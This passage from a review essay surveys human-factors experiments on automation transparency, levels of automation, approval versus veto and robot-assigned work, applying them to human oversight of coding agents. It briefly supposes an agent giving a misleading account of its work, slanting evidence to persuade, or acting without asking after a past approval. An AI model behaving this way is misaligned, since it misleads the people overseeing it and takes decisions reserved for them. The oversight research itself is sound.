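| Experiment 2: good recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

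In the first experiment, participants who received recommendations without reasons accepted more than half of the bad ones. Giving reasons cut that share by about two thirds, probably because a reason gives people something to check. If RoboLeader recommends a detour because of fog, and the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, the participant can see the mistake. Without the reason, the participant wouldn't know which of the commander's messages mattered.

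Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues had included it to make people think about the quality of the information, but they concluded that it did the opposite because it was ambiguous. A participant who learns that a report of fog or a roadside bomb is an hour old still has to work out whether it is out of date, and may find it easier to go along with the agent.

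The measurements give little support to the idea, which the researchers also suggest, that the extra detail overwhelmed people. The group with the most information reported less time pressure and frustration than the group given only reasons, and overall workload did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants with the most information were also the most aware of their surroundings, which the researchers suspect they managed by neglecting the choice of route. These participants seem more likely to have handed over that decision than to have struggled with too much to read.

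However, the count of bad recommendations accepted may overstate how complacent people were. The researchers had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. In the first experiment, participants knew nothing else about it, so someone who was unsure could reasonably take the detour.

In the first experiment, the group that received reasons without the age of the report caught the most mistakes but gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability. People who check an agent's work carefully have more opportunity to notice its faults. A designer who chose the version people liked best would have picked one in which they accepted more than twice as many bad recommendations.

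In the second experiment, the explanations made no reliable difference. Participants in all three groups accepted few bad recommendations, but they rejected far more good ones than participants in the first experiment did. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) attributes this to the map. People who knew more about their surroundings rejected more recommendations, however much the agent explained.

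They did not decide better as a result. Among people who received only the recommendation, those in the first experiment overruled RoboLeader between three and four times out of 18, and about a quarter of those decisions were mistakes. Those in the second experiment overruled it almost nine times, more than two fifths of those decisions were mistakes, and their total score was slightly lower. By the usual test of effective control, people in the second experiment had more control because their own judgement settled more of the outcomes, but they used it to reject good advice as well as bad.

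The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, but it suggests that independent information about a situation can do as much as an explanation to stop people from deferring to an agent. A coding agent, for example, could link to the firewall rule itself as well as describe it.

Explanations may also help people who are prone to complacency with machines less than they help others. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that in the second experiment, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested this tendency chose worse routes than the rest, but only when RoboLeader gave its reasons.

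### Keeping track of a robot

The first two sets of experiments gave people a decision to make. A third set tested only whether people could keep track of what an agent was doing. The agent, called the Autonomous Squad Member, was a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers and chose its own way around obstacles. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring the robot on a display.

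In the main study, each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed basic facts such as the robot's location, goal and resources. The second added the robot's main motive for its current action, such as saving time. The third added predictions, including which resources the robot would use, and the fourth added uncertainty. The simulation stopped from time to time, and participants answered questions about the robot.

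Participants were better at predicting what the robot would do when the display included predictions, unsurprisingly, since much of the answer was on the screen. They also understood the robot's reasons better with this version than with the one that showed only its motive. Both versions showed the motive, so seeing the expected result may have helped participants make sense of it. The effect was modest, and the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot. Showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, and none of the versions changed participants' workload.

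Earlier studies of the same robot were less consistent. In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015) found that more information did not improve situation awareness but did help people calibrate their trust. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that people who received more information reported more trust. The researchers took this as a sign that the display supported appropriate trust. But by Chen and colleagues' original reasoning, higher trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it.

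### How well the results hold up

Bhaskara reviewed five studies from this period, including those by Mercado, Wright, Stowers and their colleagues. Agents that gave their reasons generally helped people make better decisions, but information beyond that had mixed results. In an earlier route-planning study by Wright's group, for instance, people who saw the reasons used less fuel than people who saw only the routes. People who also saw predictions used more fuel than those who saw the reasons without predictions. Battery use did not follow this pattern.

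The studies agreed most closely on workload. None of the three that Bhaskara compared on this point found that more information increased it, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to. However, in an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, showing people the accuracy and uncertainty of an automatic system they used to classify targets improved their performance but slowed their decisions and added to their workload. An agent's designer should probably not assume that reading explanations takes people no time or effort.

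Findings on trust conflicted. In Mercado's study, trust rose when the agent's message included uncertainty, but in the Autonomous Squad Member study, including uncertainty did not increase trust. Findings on perceived usability were just as inconsistent. Bhaskara also points out that almost none of the studies checked whether transparency improved situation awareness or people's mental models, although this is how transparency is supposed to help. Wright and colleagues' full report adds one such check, which found no reliable improvement in how well people understood events.

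Jessie Chen, first author on the SAT model, co-authored at least four of the five studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five results from separate laboratories would be.

These results may not extend to agents that carry out long tasks. The human factors researchers Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson ran three studies with licensed crews in nuclear control rooms. Transparency helped the crews when the automation worked at the level of individual components, but not when an agent was running procedures.

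This is a serious problem for applying the SAT model to coding agents, because an agent working through an eight-step plan is more like the second kind of automation. The difference may come from how much the operator has to follow. An operator can check a display about one component against the component itself. An agent running a procedure makes a series of choices, each depending on the last, and by the time the operator has understood one, the agent may have moved on to the next.

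It is also possible that professionals gain less from explanations because they already know the system well. The second RoboLeader experiment suggests this, since explanations made no difference to people who had more information of their own. But expertise cannot fully account for the crews' results, because they did benefit from component-level transparency.

### Why uncertainty sometimes helps

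Uncertainty information helped in Mercado's experiment and made no difference in the Autonomous Squad Member study, while showing the age of a report did harm in the convoy experiment. The tasks differed in what people could do with the information. Mercado's students had to make a choice and could check it against separate messages. In the Autonomous Squad Member study, the people following the robotic mule had nothing to decide, so knowing that a hazard's location was uncertain could not change what they did. Participants in the convoy experiment could use a report's age only if they could judge how quickly such a report goes out of date.

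If this explanation is right, an agent should explain how what it does not know affects the person's decision. An agent that says only "The network documentation is eight months old" leaves the developer in the same position as the convoy participants. It would be more useful to add that the firewall may have changed since then and that the network team could check in five minutes.

Similarly, when the agent in the interface that Stowers and colleagues tested was uncertain how long a search for a man would take, it added that it was assuming he "will be found quickly". An operator may not know how to weigh the uncertainty but may well know that the assumption is false. Developers could likewise challenge individual assumptions in Felder and colleagues' structured plans.

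Chen and colleagues' 2018 revision of the model develops this idea with the example of an agent that reports basing its plan on three constraints. The operator, who has seen an intelligence report, tells the agent to ignore the third. Without the explanation, the operator might never have known that an unimportant constraint had shaped the plan. In the receipts case, the agent may have ruled out the shared folder because it assumed that receipts must go out at once. A developer who knows that customers don't mind waiting an hour can remove that assumption, and the agent can then keep the addresses inside the company.

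The revised model therefore makes transparency two-way, so people also tell the agent about their goals, reasons and expectations. This would give people more control than only accepting or rejecting what the agent proposes. The researchers were still planning experiments on the revised model when it appeared.

### Short tasks and scripted agents

In Mercado's experiment, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information it gave to support them was always accurate. A language-model agent writes its own account of its work, and that account may leave out the step that matters or give a reason that had little to do with the action. A convincing false reason might well be worse than no reason. The experiments show how people use truthful explanations, but not how many bad recommendations people would catch if the explanations were also unreliable.

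The scripted agents were also wrong often. RoboLeader erred in about a third of cases and Mercado's agent in three eighths. The convoy participants met a bad recommendation about once every 15 minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert. A developer whose agent makes one serious mistake in 50 recommendations has to stay alert through 49 good ones on average. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests that people would catch a smaller share of such mistakes than the 81% caught in Mercado's best condition.

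The RoboLeader sessions lasted about two hours and followed an hour and a half of training that participants had to pass. The simulation paused while they considered each recommendation. Three people fell asleep in the first experiment and two in the second, and the researchers left them out of the results. Excluding them is normal laboratory practice, but losing interest in watching an agent is part of the problem these experiments were meant to study. The sessions were also too short for participants to develop a habit like pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter" at every request for approval.

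Newer experiments, such as Pu and colleagues' test of a programming assistant, use language-model agents that behave more like the ones people work with. But unlike Wright's and Mercado's experiments, that test did not vary disclosure on its own.

In all the older experiments on recommendations, the researchers also set a correct answer in advance, and people could choose only between the options on the screen. This makes mistakes easy to count, but many of the decisions that people most want to keep have no correct answer to check against. For example, nobody can mark a developer right or wrong for refusing to give customers' addresses to another company. When a developer agrees with a well-explained recommendation on such a decision, a researcher cannot tell from the choice alone whether the explanation informed the developer's judgement or replaced it.

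## Laboratory experiments on facts, recommendations and automatic action

In the disclosure experiments, the agent nearly always recommended something, and the researchers varied what it added. An agent can also present the facts without a recommendation. At step five of the receipts plan, it could tell the developer only that the firewall blocks the mail service and what each way around it would involve. It could also recommend the outside mail company, or switch to it without asking. Researchers have compared how well people do under these three approaches, both when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

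### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice can make an aircraft's wings or its tailplane stall, and the two stalls need roughly opposite responses from the pilot. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) were developing a system to work out from an aircraft's behaviour where ice had formed. Of the 386 airline pilots who replied to their survey, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But a pilot may not be able to see ice on the tail, or any ice at night.

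Nadine Sarter, who worked on the project, and her colleague Schroeder tested what such a system should display. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), they divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, which showed where the ice was. Another had a command display, which showed what to do about it, and the third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, 16 of them with ice, in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking real ice causes in the airframe or the controls. The displays gave correct information 70% of the time.

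Both displays helped pilots when they were correct, but left them worse off than having no aid when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% when the aid was accurate and 89% when it was not. At 70% reliability, the average with the aid is about 39%, so by this measure the pilots were safer without it. If the two rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right more than about 83% of the time to reduce stalls overall. The rates might well change, though, because people tend to check a more reliable aid less.

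Those stall rates combine the two displays. When Sarter and Schroeder separated them, wrong information harmed pilots' performance more on the command display, and also more in unfamiliar icing conditions. One likely reason is that pilots can compare a report of ice on the tail with the shaking in the controls, whereas with an instruction they have to work backwards to the diagnosis before they can notice that it is wrong.

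William Crocoll and Bruce Coury found a similar difference in 1990, when people identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Unreliable advice about what to do harmed performance more than unreliable information about what the aircraft was.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers in high-risk fields should prefer status displays unless they can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may also be better when a pilot has to react at once, even if some reactions are wrong, and a status display when a wrong action would have severe consequences or there is time to think. By that reasoning, a coding agent that notices receipts going to the wrong customers should tell the developer to stop the program. The question about the firewall can wait an hour and affects customers' privacy, so the agent should start with the facts.

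Presenting only facts doesn't protect people when the machine is wrong, though. The pilots with the status display also did worse than unaided pilots when the display was wrong. An agent that misinterprets the refused connection will mislead the developer even if it presents the options neutrally.

### Taking over after a failure

People who receive bad advice are still making the decision, but when a machine that has been acting alone stops, someone has to take over a task they have not been doing. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with varying levels of automation from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, and then made the system fail. Before the failure, some people made the decisions themselves, with or without the system's suggestions.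 For others, the system acted once they agreed, acted unless they vetoed its choice, or acted alone.

People with less situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control over the task lost less of their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a machine choose a route don't weigh the alternatives as they would if they had to choose one themselves. More automation did not reliably reduce the workload that people reported.

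*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared software that shows facts with software that acts on them, in a simulation of air traffic control. For half of the 204 student participants, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass each other safely, so the student had to identify the conflicts, meaning pairs that would come too close, and order one aircraft in each to climb. For the other half, the software identified the conflicts and ordered the climbs itself. Over three half-hour sessions, both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

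The students with highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster than the students with automatic climbs, even though the second group had a log of every climb. The highlighting group had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout, so a conflict the software missed was the same kind of problem as the ones it had highlighted. Similarly, a developer whose agent acts and then reports can object to its decisions, but may be less ready to take over than if they had made similar decisions along the way.

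In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual. Students caught more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the software more than usual, but in the team's previous study, rising trust had made people slower to respond. A designer could not tell from these results whether an agent should hand back more or less of the work when its user becomes more trusting.

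### Pooling 18 experiments

Individual experiments on this subject often produce conflicting results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. This correlation is +1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent order.

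| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average rank correlation | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no difference, 1 better |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
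| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no difference, 2 better |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to do harm once it failed. Wickens had named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of the four results. The results for workload and situation awareness were close to what chance could produce, and some experiments contradicted them. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, people reported more work and had better situation awareness at higher degrees of automation.

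A rank correlation also doesn't show how large an effect is. A result of −0.34 means people tended to recover less well after more automation, but the difference might be two seconds or two minutes. In addition, the researchers counted errors such as following a machine's wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, so the last row of the table is partly another measure of performance when the machine is wrong.

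To find where the harm begins, the researchers separately analyzed six experiments comparing a machine that only interpreted information with one that also chose an action. In these experiments, the correlation with normal performance was stronger, at +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the machine starts choosing actions.

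Their explanation resembles Endsley and Kiris's. Psychologists have found that people remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. Similarly, an operator who chooses each action has to keep track of the situation, and so still knows it when the machine stops. If a machine gathers and interprets the facts, the operator loses some of that knowledge but keeps the rest by choosing the actions.

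The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a threshold is limited. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. Dietrich Manzey co-authored both of those experiments as well as the meta-analysis. Sarter and Schroeder's study was among the six but contributed only to the figure for normal performance, because its aid gave wrong information instead of breaking down.

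Every increase in automation seemed to bring some risk, so the researchers did not recommend a medium degree as the best compromise. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when recovery from failure matters. In the receipts case, this means that the agent can safely do much of the investigation into the firewall, but the developer should make at least some, though not necessarily all, of the choices that follow.

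### The dispute over professional operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, whose studies in nuclear control rooms found that transparency helped little when an agent ran procedures, doubt that the meta-analysis applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that students were the only participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. The other four used military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and show little sign of the effect the meta-analysis found. With more automation, normal performance got worse in one, did not change in two, and improved only in Sarter and Schroeder's. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a loss.

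This is a fair objection to applying the results to skilled work, but it does not show that skilled workers are immune. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery after a breakdown. The meta-analysis also counted every statistically nonsignificant difference as no difference, which can hide real effects in small experiments.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) asked licensed crews to carry out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse, but their workload did not fall.

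Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested their claim, the lumberjack effect. In the simulator, a valve failed to close, but the assistant that helped the crew with procedures kept working, and a working assistant could reasonably help people deal with a broken valve. A test of the effect would have required the assistant itself to stop or suggest a wrong step.

In the receipts case, a firewall that blocks the mail service is like the broken valve, a problem outside the agent that it may help to solve. If the agent mistakes the firewall for a temporary fault, the agent itself has failed. Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that professionals can benefit from a capable agent when the problem is outside the agent, but it doesn't cover cases where the agent itself fails.

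Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An experienced operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure normal performance, and it may have used too few crews to detect a difference. In their ratings, the crews reported feeling less involved at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered.

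Even so, Wickens and colleagues admit that their meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings, and they call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the findings may hold for simple work, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A developer reviewing an agent's changes to unfamiliar code may be more like the students than like a nuclear crew with years of experience on one plant.

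Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether a single scale of automation is useful to designers. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. Coding agents raise the same problem because, within a single task, an agent may edit files without asking, request permission to install software and only advise on where to send data.

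The age of these experiments also limits the evidence. Most used machines that followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. Macnamara (2026) argues that people may be more susceptible to bias from AI systems, because these adapt to new inputs and often imitate expert judgement. If so, the older experiments understate how much a current agent's recommendation will sway someone.

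### Approving actions and vetoing them

When an agent chooses an action, a person can still supervise it by consent, approving each proposal before the agent acts, or by exception, letting it act unless they object. Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared both methods with manual control in 2002. Their 12 participants directed one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft searching for targets. The system's proposals were correct either always or 95% of the time.

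Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. People's ratings of their workload, situation awareness and trust showed a less clear pattern, and depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the proposals as well as on the kind of supervision. The experiment supports consent as a starting point, but it had too few participants and only one type of task, so it cannot establish that consent is best in general.

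*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) provides some indirect support. In one condition, a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. In another, the computer did everything. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision, although they had more to do. This supports leaving the pilot a real decision, but the experiment does not compare consent with a veto because it had no condition in which the computer fired unless the pilot objected.

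A veto works only if the person has time to use it. The National Academies describe fast operations in which a person supervising from outside is not expected to catch an error before it happens, and can only turn the system off or change its settings afterwards. Similarly, an agent might give a developer ten seconds to object before it starts sending receipts through the outside mail company. If the developer needs two minutes to understand the consequences for customers' addresses, he or she technically has a choice but no effective control over the first batch.

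The two methods also differ when nobody is paying attention. If the developer is in a meeting, management by consent only delays the receipts, but under management by exception the agent sends the addresses.

Consent loses this advantage if the developer approves everything without reading it, because the agent's first choice then stands, as it would have under exception. Records of approval prompts in real products are better evidence of whether developers do this than short laboratory sessions are.

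### Asking the person to decide first

By the time the agent asks for approval, the developer has already seen its choice and may look for reasons to accept it instead of considering the alternatives. One remedy is for the developer to decide before seeing the recommendation.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, had to wait for the suggestion to appear, or saw it only if they asked. The researchers called these last three designs cognitive forcing because they were meant to make people think about the problem.

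Taken together, the three designs led people to accept wrong suggestions less often than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation at once, but people still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most, much as the convoy participants who caught the most mistakes rated RoboLeader lowest. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a company that adopted such a design would protect some employees better than others.

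The main result pools three designs, so it is weaker evidence for deciding first than for making people pause in general. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina used similar food choices in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). In one experiment, people chose first, then saw the system's recommendation and explanation. Their final decisions were better than without help, but they learned nothing about nutrition that they could use later. People who have already committed to an answer may treat the recommendation as a correction to copy.

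Only the agent has seen the problem, so for the developer to decide first, the agent would have to explain the firewall and the three options, let the developer pick one, and only then say which it prefers and why. Disagreement would show the developer that there is something to discuss, and agreement would mean more than an approval because the developer chose independently. The developer would still depend on the agent to describe the problem correctly and include every reasonable option.

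Deciding first also takes the most effort of these designs, so it best suits the few decisions deliberately reserved for a person.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed leaving out the recommendation in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argued that a system that recommends one option and explains it puts people in the position of accepting or rejecting its idea. In what he called evaluative AI, the person names the options worth considering, and the system gives the evidence for and against each.

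In the receipts case, the developer might ask about the shared folder. The agent would answer that the folder keeps customers' addresses inside the company and needs no firewall change, but delays receipts by up to an hour. It would describe the outside company and the firewall change the same way, without ranking the three options. The developer then has to decide how much an hour's delay matters compared with customers' privacy, which is the part of the decision the agent has least claim to make.

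Experiments have since given Miller's argument some support. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Thao Le, Miller and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against each possibility than when given a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied on the system less, although they ignored it slightly more often when it could have helped them. Similarly, in Gajos and Mamykina's last experiment, people given an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned something, which they had not done when given both.

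Both sets of experiments used short tasks with correct answers and few options. No participant was responsible for the outcome or had to deal with a system that gave false evidence. The experiments also compared recommendations with evidence that the researchers had designed to be balanced.

An agent that writes up the evidence itself can favour one option without recommending it. It might give three advantages of the outside company and one of the shared folder, or mention the delay first and the privacy problem second. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study shows what a persuasive agent could do, but not how far ordinary advice within a team distorts decisions, because a coding agent isn't normally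 instructed to persuade anyone and a colleague can check its statements against the code.

A designer can make such slanting harder by requiring the agent to cover the same points for every option, such as cost, delay, reversibility and who receives the data. The agent should still give its own view if the developer asks. It would be irritating if an expert colleague refused to say which option looked best, and the agent's opinion may be the most useful thing it can give someone who knows little about mail systems.

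### Agreeing with a choice but not its reasons

The tasks in the icing and air traffic control experiments had correct answers. But many choices people bring to an AI adviser depend on their values, and a person can then agree with a recommendation while rejecting the reason for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) separated agreement with the recommendation from agreement with the reason.

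They first had 121 people in the United States and Britain complete a questionnaire about their values. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children, with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended declining the promotion because being present is how a parent cares for children. A second also recommended declining it, but because this would leave the person free for a bigger job later. The third recommended accepting it because the extra money would help support the family.

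Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only the decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to raise an alternative, as long as the adviser argues from something they care about.

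The finding is about which adviser people preferred, and the researchers did not measure whether the advice changed or improved a decision. They also used the questionnaire to infer which option each person would favour, instead of asking them. Someone who values family highly might still have meant to take the promotion, in which case the adviser they picked agreed with them.

The preference faded when participants considered giving the same advisers new tasks. Among those who chose an adviser, none of the three was reliably preferred. Participants refused to consult any adviser in 12% of cases, to let one draft a message for them to review in 27%, and to let one act for them in 38%. The clearest comparison is between consulting and acting, because both involved the same six tasks, including apologising to someone and screening job candidates, while the drafting tasks were different. All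 of the choices were hypothetical, so participants who refused help did not have to do the work themselves.

People with stronger preferences between competing values were also less willing to involve an adviser in the consulting and drafting stages. The third of participants with the strongest preferences chose no adviser in 17% of consulting choices and 41% of drafting choices, compared with 5% and 16% for the third with the weakest. The researchers found no reliable relationship between the strength of these preferences and willingness to let an adviser act.

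These results give a reason not to treat approval of a recommendation as permission to make the next decision. Suppose the agent recommends the shared folder because it needs the fewest changes to the code, and the developer approves because it keeps customers' addresses inside the company. The next time, the option with the fewest changes may send the addresses outside the company. If the agent has taken the approval as evidence of what the developer wants, it may choose that option without asking. The developer could prevent this by correcting the agent's reason when approving the folder, but only if the agent had stated it.

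## Experiments on who assigns the work in human-robot teams

Before a team can carry out a plan, someone has to decide who does each part. A developer does this when they keep one file to edit themselves and give the rest to coding agents. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues at MIT tested what happens when a robot assigns the work instead.

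### Assigning jobs in a Lego workshop

The 24 participants came from around a university campus. Each worked with a human assistant, played by an experimenter, and a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The team had to fetch eight kits of Lego parts, check them and build them. The robot could only fetch kits, which took it two minutes each. Only one team member could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

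Each participant worked three rounds, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned all 16 jobs. In another, the participant chose only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the remaining round, the robot assigned everything. The robot always used a scheduling program to decide the order of the jobs, so participants never had complete control. The researchers told participants how long each team member needed for each job and asked them to keep the total time for planning and work as short as possible.

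| Average time in seconds | Person assigns all jobs | Shared | Robot assigns all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Fetching and building | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Total | 897 | 672 | 550 |

The robot's schedules saved about a minute of work compared with the participants' own. More than four fifths of its advantage came from planning faster. Participants planned for the whole team only once, on a blank sheet of paper, so practice or a better tool might have narrowed the gap.

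Participants were keenest to work with the robot again when it assigned all the work, and least keen when they had to assign it all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like shared control best, because they could pick the jobs they enjoyed and let the robot assign the rest. Sharing did not beat full robot control on any questionnaire item. In their 2014 report of the same experiment, Gombolay and colleagues found that robot control reliably beat sharing on two of the 21 items participants rated after each round: satisfaction with the team's performance and the belief that it had worked as fast as possible. The 2015 article lists seven such items, so those two are the best supported.

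One participant wrote that planning for three "was a headache for me". Another liked that the leader's ego could not influence the robot's schedule. But another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Some wanted the robot to assign the jobs and let people overrule it, which none of the rounds allowed.

### What the participants gave up

Gombolay and colleagues concluded that people would rather belong to an efficient team than have a say in its schedule. That seems right for this task, but the researchers had already set the goal of finishing quickly, and a computer could work out a nearly ideal way to reach it. Participants who let the robot assign the jobs gave up a calculation more than a judgement. A developer might be just as happy to let an agent decide which of several agents edits which file. But no program can calculate whether customers'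 addresses should be allowed to leave the company. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often described letting AI do much of a task while people kept the consequential decisions, and choosing who fetches a box of Lego is not very consequential.

The stakes were also low, and the robot's schedules never failed. Participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with a robot that did not threaten their jobs. The researchers acknowledge that factory workers, who might spend years with a robot, could feel differently.

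The wording of the questions also matters, because asking participants whether they would want to work with the robot again under each arrangement mixes their opinion of the robot with their wish for control. When participants assigned all the jobs, the robot did little more than carry things slowly. It was much more useful when it also did the planning. Every participant had to try all three arrangements, so they rated handing over the schedule but never chose to do it. Their ratings are still better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, because they came from experience.

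Gombolay and colleagues' second experiment helps separate these explanations. They replaced the robot with a human co-leader and ran the same three rounds with another 24 people. The co-leader fetched at the robot's pace and pretended to draw up schedules with pen and paper, while an experimenter secretly ran the same scheduling program. If people had only wanted a good schedule, they should have been just as eager to leave the scheduling to the human as to the robot.

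In the second experiment, which used a human co-leader, participants were most satisfied with the team's performance and speed when the co-leader assigned all the jobs, and least satisfied when they shared that task. But their wish to work with the co-leader again did not reliably depend on who assigned the jobs. They also felt more liked, understood and trusted by the co-leader than participants in the first experiment had felt by the robot. Being given an important job may improve people's view of a robot more than their view of a human. The researchers recommended giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, but two short experiments with Lego are not enough to justify that.

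When people chose only their own jobs, they also took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them, but about 11% less than the human co-leader would have. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how long they will take and overestimate how long others will. But participants could see everyone's times, so distrust of the robot seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Knowing less about the team's work

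Earlier experiments had found that people who leave decisions to automation can lose situation awareness. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, tested whether this also happened in the Lego workshop. They gave each of 20 new participants only one of the three arrangements. Once the schedule was ready, everyone had three minutes to study it.

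About 200 seconds into the work, the researchers stopped the team without warning. They asked participants what each member was doing, had just done, had done so far and would do later. Each job that a participant named wrongly or left out counted as a mistake.

| Average number of mistakes about the team | Person assigns all jobs | Shared | Robot assigns all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in progress | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
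| All jobs completed so far | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

When the robot assigned everything, participants made reliably more mistakes for jobs in progress than when they shared the task, and reliably more for completed jobs than when they assigned everything themselves. The researchers report no reliable difference for jobs just finished or still to come.

Each group had only about seven people, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain. Nearly eight mistakes about completed jobs is also strangely high so soon after the start, when the team could have finished only a few jobs. Some participants may have misunderstood the question.

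Even so, participants who received the robot's schedule and had time to read it knew less about what was happening than those who had helped to make one. This fits the finding that people remember answers better when they produce them. The participants who planned may also have known more because they spent extra minutes thinking about the jobs, beyond the three that everyone had. In either case, a developer who reads and approves an agent's eight-step plan may know it less well than one who helped to write it.

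Participants who left all the assigning to the robot were less confident about what the team was doing, so they seem to have noticed that they were losing track. Confidence reflected accuracy less well when participants shared control with the robot. They were less confident about the jobs in progress than participants who had assigned everything themselves, but they did not make more mistakes.

The researchers also asked who should do the remaining jobs if the robot dropped out, but the paper gives no result for this. The question was the closest they came to testing whether people could take the schedule back. The experiment ended with the questionnaire, so nobody had to take over, unlike in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment.

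People were happiest to leave the schedule to the robot, but those who did knew less about the work. In the preference experiment, participants rated the arrangement after rounds in which the robot's scheduling had worked, so they had no reason to care about the details they had stopped following. They would need those details only if the robot broke down or someone had to reassign the jobs quickly. Designers who rely on people's preferences after a smooth trial will therefore tend to choose the arrangement that leaves people least prepared for those situations.

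Gombolay and colleagues advise leaving the main authority with people when human intervention is likely, or when a poorly informed decision would have serious consequences. Otherwise, they would let the robot schedule the work. This is sensible, but someone has to judge in advance how likely an intervention is. For example, the developer who approved the receipts plan did not know that the firewall would stop it at step five.

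### What people want from a robot that assigns work

The 2017 paper also describes two experiments on people's preferences and workloads. The robot assigned the jobs in every round of both, so the experiments show how people react to its choices but don't measure what people lose by giving up control.

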